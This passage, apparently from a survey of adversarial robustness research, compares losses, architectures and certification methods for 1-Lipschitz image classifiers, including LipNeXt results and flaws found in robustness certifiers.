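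When w is very short, every w·z is close to zero and log(1 + exp(−w·z)) is approximately log 2 − w·z/2. The average loss is then

log 2 − ½ · w·(average of z).

If the length of w is fixed, this is lowest when w points in the direction of the average of z, which also gives the largest average margin, counting errors as negative margins.

When w is very long, the loss on a correctly classified example is approximately exp(−w·z), and the example with the smallest margin dominates the average. If the smallest margin is γ and there are n examples, the average loss lies between exp(−Lγ)/n and exp(−Lγ). A direction with a larger minimum margin γ* therefore has a lower loss once L·(γ* − γ) exceeds log n. As L tends to infinity, the direction of w approaches the one with the largest minimum margin. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent with no limit on w converges to the same direction.

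Suppose nine of ten examples have z = (3, 1) and the tenth has z = (−1, 2). The average z is (2.6, 1.1), while the direction with the largest minimum margin is (1, 4). The table also gives the solutions for two intermediate limits.

| Limit on the length of w | Margin of the nine | Margin of the one | Robust accuracy, ε = 1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 3.15 | −0.14 | 90% | 90% |
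| 1 | 2.83 | 0.70 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 100% | 0% |
| None | 1.70 | 1.70 | 100% | 0% |

With the tightest limit, the classifier gets one example wrong and gives the other nine large margins. It does worse at ε = 1 than a classifier with no limit, but much better at ε = 2. Loosening the limit to 1 is enough to correct the error, and reduces the margins of the other nine examples by only a tenth.

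With other data, a tight limit can reduce robustness at the larger budget, even for a linear classifier. Suppose nine examples have z = (0, 2.5) and one has z = (25, 0). The distant example dominates the average, so a very tight limit gives it a margin of 18.6 and leaves the others with 1.67. Without a limit, all ten have a margin of 2.49. Both classifiers are robust on every example at ε = 1, but at ε = 2 the tightly limited classifier is robust only on the distant example, while the unlimited one is still robust on all ten.

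### Temperature in 1-Lipschitz networks

Béthune and colleagues extend the small-score calculation from linear classifiers to all 1-Lipschitz functions. At a very high temperature, minimising cross-entropy maximises the average of y·f(x), which they call the mean certifiable robustness. They prove that for some pairs of classes that do not overlap, every function that maximises this average misclassifies almost half the inputs.

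One of their experiments closely resembles the example with nine points and one. Each class consisted of two clusters, one with 90% of the data and one with 10%. A 1-Lipschitz network trained at a low temperature fitted both clusters, while one trained at a high temperature treated the small cluster as noise and ignored it. (Their own temperature parameter multiplies the logits instead of dividing them, so their high values correspond to low temperatures as defined in this field's more common usage.)

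Béthune and colleagues trained small 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks, with about 400,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10 and varied the temperature. Lower temperatures gave higher clean accuracy and less robustness. With a suitable setting, such a network reached 88.2% validation accuracy without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout. They conclude that the default temperature of 1 is partly responsible for the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks. The result supports this conclusion for clean accuracy, but the most accurate setting was not the most robust.

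Other losses have settings that do the same job. A hinge loss has a required margin m, and the hinge–Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss combines that hinge with the average score:

−y·f(x) + α · max(0, m − y·f(x)).

At α = 0 the loss only maximises the average, and as α grows it behaves more like the hinge loss. Tuning either m or α traded accuracy against robustness in a similar way for the CIFAR-10 networks.

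The best temperature also depends on the amount of data. Béthune and colleagues trained networks on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set. At high temperatures, training and validation accuracy were close but levelled off at a low value. At lower temperatures, the network fitted the training images better but needed more of them to close the gap between training and validation accuracy. An unconstrained network overfitted badly.

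### The AOL loss

Prach and Lampert's loss for 1-Lipschitz networks has both a temperature and a required margin m, the offset. It is known as the AOL loss, after their almost orthogonal layers. For two classes and a logit margin M, the formula that Brau and colleagues give becomes

T · log(1 + exp((m − M)/T)).

As T approaches zero, this becomes the hinge loss max(0, m − M), which is zero for every example that has the required margin. As T becomes large, it approaches a constant plus (m − M)/2, so extra margin lowers the loss equally on every example. An example that exceeds the required margin by 0.5 has a weight in the gradient of about 0.00005 at T = 0.05 and 0.38 at T = 1. The temperature therefore controls how much training continues to enlarge margins that are already sufficient.

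According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature improves certified robust accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy more. The CIFAR-10 results that Lai and colleagues collected fit this description. A large AOL network had a clean accuracy of 71.6% and a certified robust accuracy of 49.0% at an ℓ2 budget of 108/255. BRONet-L, trained without the special loss described below, had 81.0% and 43.0%. At 36/255, BRONet-L had the higher certified robust accuracy, 70.2% compared with 64.0% for the AOL network. The two networks also have different layers and sizes, so the loss may explain only part of the difference.

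### A loss calibrated to the margin

A fixed temperature makes sense when the Lipschitz constant is also fixed. In methods that let the constant change during training, the same temperature can be strict at one stage and lenient at another. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (Losch, Stutz and colleagues, 2023) therefore ties the temperature to the constant in a calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss (CLL).

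For two classes and a single score, let r = y·f(x)/L. This is the certified radius for a correct prediction, and it is negative for an error. The loss on each example is

log(1 + exp((ε − r)/σ)), with σ = ε / log((1 − p)/p).

The user chooses the target radius ε and a probability p, which together determine σ. The loss is log(1/p) for an example on the decision boundary, log 2 for one with a certified radius of ε, and about p for one with a radius of 2ε. With p = 0.001, these are 6.9, 0.69 and 0.001. With p = 0.1, they are 2.3, 0.69 and 0.11, so the loss penalises falling short of the target much less. Losch and colleagues call this tolerance "slack".

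The loss depends on the scores only through r, so multiplying all the scores by ten does not change it. L can therefore grow, so Losch and colleagues add a small penalty λL² to limit it. Values of λ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴ gave similar results on CIFAR-10. Larger values reduced accuracy, and so did much smaller ones, for reasons they could not explain.

The steepness of the scaled score that enters the loss, 1/σ, determines how tight the limit is. More slack (a larger p) means a smaller 1/σ and a smoother classifier. Losch and colleagues describe the steepness as inversely proportional to p, but their formula is logarithmic in p, so a thousandfold change in p may change the steepness by only a small factor. The steepness values they report also fit the formula only if p is halved first. For example, with ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01, they report 10.6, whereas the formula gives 9.2 as printed and 10.6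 with p halved.

With several classes, the loss divides the gap between the correct score and each rival score by a Lipschitz constant for that pair, as certified radius maximisation does. It then adds an offset to every rival. With two classes, this version reaches log 2 at a certified radius of 2ε instead of ε, so it requires a larger margin for the same ε.

Lipschitz-margin training (LMT) leaves the scale of the scores uncontrolled. In the same notation, its loss with two classes is log(1 + exp(√2·L·(ε − r))), so √2·L takes the place of 1/σ. Scaling up all the scores lowers this loss for examples with a certified radius above ε and raises it for those with a smaller radius. If many examples have a radius below ε, training keeps the scale small, which makes it treat examples more alike and smooths the boundary further.

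### Over-smoothing on two moons

Losch and colleagues demonstrate the problem on "two moons", a set of points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents. They placed the crescents so that a boundary between them could stay 0.15 away from every point, and trained seven-layer networks on 2,000 points.

GloRo, which adds a "not certified" output to the classifier, failed to certify some points even when the target was the true margin of 0.15. At larger targets, its boundary became almost a straight line, which can't separate interlocking crescents. Losch and colleagues also tested networks with built-in Lipschitz limits and orthogonal convolutions, using three depths and three strengths of margin regularisation, and none of the nine networks certified more than 90% of the points. With CLL and p = 10⁻¹², the network classified and certified every point at 0.15, and its certified robust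 accuracy fell only slowly at larger targets.

These comparisons change the whole training method. A better test of tightness is to change only p, which they also did, keeping the data, network design and target radius the same. Tightening the limit this way was enough to ruin the classifier. At p = 0.0001, the network certified almost every point. At p = 0.25, it looked much like GloRo's, with training points left inside the margin. At p = 0.75, the boundary was almost piecewise linear. By the formula with p halved, these settings correspond to a steepness of about 66, 13 and 3.4.

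### Calibrated training on images

In their image experiments, Losch and colleagues took existing methods, replaced the loss with CLL, and chose ε and p so that clean accuracy roughly matched or exceeded the original method's. CPL and SLL are residual networks with built-in Lipschitz limits, and the network for Tiny-ImageNet has 20 orthogonal convolutional layers. The last two columns give certified robust accuracy in ℓ2. The CLL figures are averages over nine runs.

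| Dataset and network | Loss | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seven-layer network | GloRo | 77.4% | 59.6% | 24.8% |
| | CLL | 77.6% | 61.4% | 29.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CPL | Original | 78.5% | 64.4% | 33.0% |
| | CLL | 78.8% | 65.9% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10, SLL | AOL | 73.3% | 65.8% | 51.3% |
| | CLL | 73.0% | 65.5% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-100, CPL | Original | 47.8% | 33.4% | 12.6% |
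| | CLL | 47.9% | 36.3% | 21.5% |
| CIFAR-100, SLL | AOL | 46.5% | 36.5% | 23.3% |
| | CLL | 46.9% | 36.6% | 23.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, orthogonal | Original | 31.7% | 21.0% | 7.5% |
| | CLL | 32.6% | 26.0% | 15.5% |

The clearest result is for CPL on CIFAR-100, where certified robust accuracy at the largest perturbation budget, 108/255, rose from 12.6% to 21.5% while clean accuracy hardly changed. The network already had a Lipschitz limit. Losch and colleagues removed the limit on the last layer, but the main change was a new loss, CLL. The steepness of the scores entering the loss rose from 1.6 to 7.6, so the gain came with a looser effective limit. But CLL also has its own target radius, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that radius from the effect of the looser limit.

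CLL barely improved SLL, because SLL already used the AOL loss. In a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant, the CLL and AOL losses are nearly the same, with the AOL temperature in place of σ·L. This suggests that CLL's gains on CPL came from a suitable offset and temperature, which the AOL loss can also provide.

The paper's title refers to large Lipschitz constants, such as the 709 of a CLL network for CIFAR-10. A GloRo network of the same design had a constant of 15.8 and a lower certified robust accuracy. But CLL divides the scores by the constant, so the 709 reflects only their scale. After that division, the CLL network's effective constant was 11.6, which is lower than GloRo's. In Losch and colleagues' own rerun of GloRo, on the seven-layer network in the table, GloRo's constant was 7.4, against 11.6 for CLL. CLL's effective constant was larger in only one of the two comparisons,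 so it can't be the whole explanation for CLL's advantage.

Varying p on CIFAR-10 showed that some tightness is useful. As p rose from 0.01 to 0.8, clean accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, while certified robust accuracy peaked at 61.9% at p = 0.4 and then declined. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger target radius with less slack was slightly better than a smaller one with more slack. Raising ε from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowering p from 0.05 to 0.005 increased clean accuracy from 37.1% to 37.5% and certified robust accuracy at 36/255 from 25.7% to 26.0%.

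Losch and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary temperature would do the same for GloRo. It had almost no effect on accuracy or on the effective constant, because the network could rescale its scores to cancel it. The temperature is a useful control in a 1-Lipschitz network because such a network can't rescale its scores this way.

### The logit-annealing loss

Losses that keep rewarding larger margins can spend too much of a network's limited steepness on easy images. Sahil Singla and colleagues had proposed certificate regularisation, which subtracts γ·max(M, 0) from cross-entropy and so rewards extra logit margin at the same rate however large it already is. Lai and colleagues argue that this term can dominate the gradient and that its gradient jumps at M = 0. Their alternative for BRONet, the logit-annealing loss, is

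−T · (1 − q)^β · log q,

where q is the probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset from its logit and dividing the logits by T. Without the middle factor, this is the AOL loss. With β = 2, that factor multiplies the loss by 0.25 when q is 0.5 but by only 0.01 when q is 0.9. Images with comfortable margins soon stop affecting training.

Lai and colleagues justify this design with a theorem that is meant to show that Lipschitz networks can't give every example a large margin. It puts a lower bound on a loss that penalises small margins:

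margin loss ≥ error rate − 2 · (complexity of the network) − (a term that shrinks with more data).

They then show that the complexity is at most L/τ times the average length of the input vectors, where τ is the margin at which the penalty ends. This bound is too loose to be informative for images of ordinary size. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, so with L = 1 and τ = 1 the complexity term could be far larger than any error rate. The conclusion is still reasonable, because the distances between images of different classes directly limit the margins.

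On CIFAR-100, logit annealing spread margins more evenly than certificate regularisation. The median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularisation had the largest variance, which fits the criticism that it enlarges margins that are already large.

The effect on accuracy depends on the dataset and the budget. The table gives the change in percentage points when Lai and colleagues added logit annealing to the same network. LiResNet is an earlier Lipschitz-regularised residual network.

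| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet-M | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 with 4 million generated images, LiResNet | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-100, BRONet-M | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet, BRONet | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.1 |

For BRONet-M on CIFAR-10, the loss helped at the smallest budget and hurt at the largest. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it helped most at the larger budgets. Adding generated images to CIFAR-10 also reversed the pattern, although that experiment used a different network. As in the two linear examples, the same change to training can help more against small perturbations on one dataset and large ones on another.

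### What 1-Lipschitz networks can represent

Lai and colleagues attribute the difficulty of training Lipschitz networks to limited capacity, whereas Béthune and colleagues blame the loss function. They disagree partly about what counts as capacity. A 1-Lipschitz function can have almost any decision boundary, but its scores near that boundary can't be arbitrarily large. Whether a particular architecture can represent every 1-Lipschitz function is a separate question.

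A ReLU network whose layers have spectral norms of at most one can't have a slope of one almost everywhere unless it is linear. No layer can lengthen the gradient as it passes backwards, and a ReLU that is off blocks its part of the gradient. The gradient therefore keeps its full length only if every unit that affects the output is on, which makes the network linear. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves this result for any 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on each value separately and never decreases. Such a network can't compute |x|, because |x| isn't linear but has a slope of size one everywhere except at zero.

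It can, however, compute |x|/2, using the two-unit network for |x| with each layer scaled down to norm one. It can still separate inputs with |x| below 1 from the rest, but its certified radii are half as large as they could be. At a fixed temperature, halving the scores also has the same effect as halving the Lipschitz limit. Norm-bounded ReLU layers reduce a function's slope when they bend it, which makes the effective limit tighter than the stated one.

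GroupSort avoids this loss because it only reorders values, which preserves the length of the gradient. In one test, networks had to reproduce cone-shaped functions with 128 inputs, and a perfect score was 1. With three layers, ReLU scored 0.51, sorting values in pairs scored 0.87, and sorting each whole layer scored 1.00. With 512 inputs, ReLU's score fell to 0.46 and that of sorting in pairs fell to 0.72.

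The difference also appeared on MNIST, where networks with orthogonal weights and a Lipschitz limit of 10 reached a Lipschitz constant of almost 10 with GroupSort but only about 8 with ReLU. At the tightest limits, about 10% of the units in the ReLU networks were active for every training image, so they acted linearly.

*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* also proves that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired. The theorem covers inputs whose distances are measured in ℓ2, but it bounds the later layers in the ℓ∞ norm. Most networks in practice bound the spectral norm instead, and the paper leaves open whether the result holds for them. Béthune and colleagues rely on the ℓ∞ version in their theory but use orthogonal weights in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the networks they trained.

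Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved that ReLU can also be enough if the network has residual connections. Their layers have the form

x − τ · Wᵀ · ReLU(Wx + b),

with a step size τ between 0 and 2/‖W‖². A layer of this form never increases the distance between two inputs. The skip connection also lets the gradient through when a ReLU is off. With τ = 2 and W = (−1, 1)/√2, the layer turns a pair of numbers into their maximum and their minimum, which is what GroupSort does to a pair.

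This is the main step in their constructive proof. Any continuous function made of linear pieces is a maximum of several minimums of linear functions, so a stack of these layers can build it exactly. These functions can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded set of inputs. One version of the theorem lets both width and depth grow. Another fixes the width at the number of inputs plus three (3,075 for CIFAR-10) and adds specially constrained linear layers between the residual ones.

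CPL is a residual design of this type, but the theorem doesn't quite cover existing networks. The version closest to them requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz but doesn't separately limit its first linear layer. Existing networks limit that layer's norm to one, and it is unknown whether they can still approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. The fixed-width version explicitly limits every layer, but Murari and colleagues have analysed this new architecture only in theory.

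Classifiers with many classes need several outputs. Murari and colleagues show that similar residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, but the approximating networks may exceed the limit, which would invalidate a certificate that assumed a constant of one. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* has a result for several outputs with networks that respect the limit, but only with the ℓ∞ norm on both inputs and outputs. Brau and colleagues still list as open whether networks that respect the limit can approximate all such functions under the ℓ2 norm, which most certified image classifiers use.

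## Robustness measured by attack and robustness proved

Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Papers on adversarial training usually report how many test images survive an attack, while papers on Lipschitz networks report how many can be proved safe. Two of the best recent CIFAR-10 results are 74% for an adversarially trained network and 81.7% for a Lipschitz network. These scores don't show which network is more robust, because 74% is an attack score in ℓ∞ and 81.7% is a certified score in ℓ2 at a different perturbation budget.

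### When the two kinds of score can be compared

Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If two networks are tested on the same images with the same norm and budget, and one's certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack, the first must be more robust on those images. Otherwise, we can't tell from these two figures which is more robust. For instance, at an ℓ2 budget of 108/255, BRONet-M's certified accuracy is below 50% and its accuracy under attack is above 50%, so a network with 50% accuracy under attack might be more or less robust than BRONet-M.

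The gap between the robustness that can be proved and the upper bound set by attacks depends heavily on the task. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, proved that 95.7% of an MNIST network's predictions would not change at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, and attacks showed that the true share was at most 1.7 points higher. For a CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.141, the same certifier proved 46.1% of predictions robust. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found attacks that changed at least 33.4% of predictions, so about a fifth of the test set was neither proved robust nor successfully attacked.

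A low certified accuracy is weak evidence against an adversarially trained network because, as Brau and colleagues point out, a network can be hard to fool even when its robustness cannot be proved. Accuracy under attack depends on how strong the attack is. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, reports results from three of AutoAttack's four attacks, with 40 steps instead of the default 100, on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images, because of limited computing resources. Fewer attacks and fewer steps both tend to raise the measured accuracy.

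Converting between norms doesn't make the results comparable. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the usual one for adversarial training, allows ℓ2 changes of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, about twelve times the 36/255 that papers on Lipschitz networks usually certify. In the other direction, an ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 guarantees protection only up to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.65/255, less than one brightness step.

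This mismatch explains much of Liang and Huang's 2021 result, in which the network with orthogonal convolutions kept 8.4% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, against 59.5% for the best methods of the time. Its designers built it for ℓ2 robustness and small certified radii, while the leading methods were trained against ℓ∞ attacks of that size. The result shows that ℓ2 control gives little protection against large ℓ∞ attacks, but not which approach works better in ℓ2.

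### The best attack score

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured the 74% with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a very large residual network on 300 million CIFAR-10-style images from generative models. The previous best was 71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked the network first on CIFAR-10 in June 2026, and Brau and colleagues called the result the state of the art that October.

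Bartoldson and colleagues also trained many smaller networks to estimate how much further this approach could go. They fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct training images, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available in 2024. Their record network took a little over 10²¹.

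Flaws in the test may explain part of the missing 10%. In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some no longer looked like their original class. Yang and colleagues' finding that the CIFAR-10 classes are well separated describes the images in the dataset, but an attack can still produce images between them that people would label differently. A network that kept every original label at 8/255 would therefore sometimes be wrong by human standards.

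### LipNeXt

The best certified results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which describes a 1-Lipschitz network with up to two billion parameters. Earlier designs stopped improving at much smaller sizes, and keeping their layers orthogonal took a lot of computation.

LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around at the image edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Apart from a possible change of sign, such a filter just moves the image sideways or up and down. Each LipNeXt block therefore works as follows:

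1. Add a learned value to each position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift some of the channels by one position in each of the four directions, and leave the rest in place.
4. Undo the mixing with Rᵀ, then apply a second orthogonal matrix and add a bias.
5. Take the absolute value of some of the channels.

No step can increase the distance between two inputs. During training, the optimiser multiplies each orthogonal matrix by exp(Δ), where Δ is a small skew-symmetric update. Because Δ is small, the first few terms of the exponential series, such as I + Δ + Δ²/2, are usually accurate enough. The small truncation errors accumulate, so at the end of each epoch the optimiser replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

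LipNeXt limits the Lipschitz constant and also trains with EMMA, a loss that extends GloRo's and requires a margin over the currently closest rival class. The table compares its ℓ2 results on CIFAR-10 with those of BRONet, which is trained with its own logit-annealing loss.

| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
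| BRONet, 68 million parameters | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At similar size and without generated images, LipNeXt's lead over BRONet grows with the perturbation budget, from 0.6 points to 3.4. With generated images, the largest LipNeXt leads by 3.4 points at 36/255 but only 1.3 at 108/255, despite having over seven times as many parameters. Without generated images, the large AOL network from the previous section beats both at 108/255, with 49.0%, though its clean accuracy is much lower.

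On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each budget, with a maximum training radius 1.5 times the test radius. At a budget of 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy. BRONet's certified accuracy was 37.6% without generated images and 40.7% with them, so LipNeXt, which used none, leads the best earlier result by only half a point. At a budget of 1, LipNeXt certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, but it is about forty times the size of the LiResNet in this comparison. More than three quarters of the test images are still either misclassified or have no valid certificate at that budget.

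### What more data buys

Training on generated images raised the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt's certified accuracy more at larger perturbation budgets, by 6.0 points at 36/255, 9.2 at 72/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. Without these images, enlarging the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at 72/255 and 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset.

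Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured the effect of data more systematically. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets to keep total computation constant. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, while more computation on the same data helped much less.

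The gain of five points per doubling can't continue indefinitely, because one of their networks certified 61.7% and would pass 100% after eight doublings, at about 13 million images. In their experiments, the curve was nearly flat for the smallest CIFAR-100 subsets, where the networks did little better than chance, and it flattened again on MNIST as accuracy approached its ceiling.

Prach and Lampert also give a theoretical reason why robust classifiers may need much more data. In their construction, every coordinate of an input except the last is +1 or −1 at random, and the label is an arbitrary function of those signs. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the last coordinate, but an attacker with a budget of δ can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function.

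With 1,000 training examples, the construction has 16 random signs, which give 65,536 combinations. The training set covers at most 1.5% of them and provides no information about the others. On average over all such functions, no learning method can reach 51% robust accuracy, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. When they removed the 512 directions with the most variation, only about 2% of the variance remained, yet a standard network trained on it still reached about 85% test accuracy. Such small differences are of little use to a robust classifier. When they kept only the top 16 directions, which hold 72% of the variance, a standard network fitted at least 99% of the training images but classified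 only 43% of the test images correctly.

These experiments also give evidence on whether limited capacity or the loss function holds Lipschitz networks back. A 1-Lipschitz network certified nearly all its CIFAR-10 training images at a radius of 1, so it had enough capacity for the data available, but it did much worse on test images. One architecture reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending only on the loss. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to help once there is more data, which fits the LipNeXt results.

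### Lipschitz penalties added to adversarial training

Training can also combine the two approaches. Both the Parseval penalty and limits on spectral norms made adversarially trained networks more robust. In experiments by Finlay and colleagues, adding their Lipschitz penalty to adversarial training with a tanh layer raised robust accuracy by 8.6 points at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, but by only 0.6 at 0.1. All these results predate AutoAttack, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

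Adversarial training already acts much like a penalty on the local Jacobian, so an extra penalty on the same gradients is partly redundant, and it would not be surprising if adding one brought only a small gain. A limit on the weights, however, also affects regions that the training attacks never reach.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the best adversarially trained network with a kind of smoothness penalty. They used TRADES, which penalises changes in the network's predictions within the perturbation budget. This controls local changes but does not bound the global Lipschitz constant, so it provides no certificate.

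### Errors in GloRo's certifier

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee about a network, but a program has to calculate it. Tobler and colleagues found that GloRo's reference program could issue false certificates.

Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, without GloRo or any other robustness method, to 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. The two changes cancel, so the network's predictions and its true Lipschitz constant stay essentially the same. But the certification program mishandled very small weights and calculated a constant that was far too small. It reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the images it had certified, out of 10,000 test images.

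The bug matters most when someone else supplies the network. A person who chooses the initial weights could exploit it even if the network then goes through robust training. A separate bug made the program certify, at any budget, any input whose class scores were all equal. Such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary, so its true radius is zero.

To avoid these problems, Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier that calculates with exact fractions. They wrote it in Dafny, a language that checks proofs about a program's code. On an MNIST network they trained with GloRo, the new certifier certified 95.74% of predictions at a budget of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the old program. On CIFAR-10, certified robust accuracy differed by 0.22 points. The bugs therefore made little difference on networks trained in the normal way.

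However, the formally verified results are much weaker than the records. The new certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Its CIFAR-10 network had a certified robust accuracy of 35.95% at a budget of 0.141 (36/255). LipNeXt reaches 81.7% at the same budget.

### Estimating the spectral norm from below

Even a correct implementation of power iteration can produce invalid certificates, because the estimate approaches the spectral norm from below. For example, the matrix that doubles the first coordinate of a vector and leaves the second unchanged has a spectral norm of 2, but power iteration starting from (1, 1) gives 1.58, then 1.955, then 1.997. An underestimate of 1% in each of 20 layers would inflate the certified radius by about 22%.

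Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the singular values, so the largest one dominates. After n steps, the bound is the 2ⁿ-th root of the resulting matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For the same matrix, successive bounds are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. Stopping early makes the certificate smaller but keeps it valid.

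This is slow in exact fractions, taking tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray developed a version that uses ordinary double-precision arithmetic and tracks its own rounding errors. It took 19.5 seconds and gave almost identical bounds.

### Rounding inside the network

Exact arithmetic in the certifier leaves another gap between the proof and the network as it runs, because the network uses floating point and rounds the result of each operation. A rounded network has no finite Lipschitz constant, since its output can jump by a fixed amount between two almost identical inputs.

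Murray tested whether the slack in Lipschitz bounds is large enough to absorb these errors, using three networks that Tobler and colleagues had certified. The slack was not always enough. In float32, the usual 32-bit format, Murray found false certificates for every network, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the budgets people use in practice, an attack found no false certificates for ordinary test images.

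The result changed when Murray assumed that an attacker had chosen the weights. Adding a million to every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer, and subtracting the effect in the output layer, changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic. In float32 it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered network kept 98.33% accuracy and had certificates for 9,549 test images at a budget of 0.3, but an attack refuted 24 of those certificates. The same trick produced at least 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, 7.9% of the total.

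Murray's remedy requires a larger logit margin. The top logit's lead over each other logit must exceed the Lipschitz constant for that pair times ε, plus a bound on the rounding error at any input within the perturbation budget. The table shows the effect on certified robust accuracy in float32. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision to measure some of the errors instead of assuming their worst-case values.

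| Dataset and ℓ2 budget | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding | With measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing), 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss is large on CIFAR-10 because the rounding bound grows with the length of the input vector, while the rest of the required margin grows with the budget. Murray's bound allows for an input length 207 times the budget on CIFAR-10, but only 35 times the budget on a set of handwritten characters, where a network with the same architecture lost less than one point.

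These results may matter for LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only about eight significant binary digits. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Murray's certifier rejects any network in which a layer's number of inputs times the relative rounding error is one or more. For a layer with 2,048 inputs running entirely in bfloat16, the result would be 8, although graphics processors usually sum the products of inputs and weights at higher precision. Running the trained network in double precision would greatly reduce the problem. In that format, allowing for rounding did not reduce the number of certificates for any network that Murray tested.
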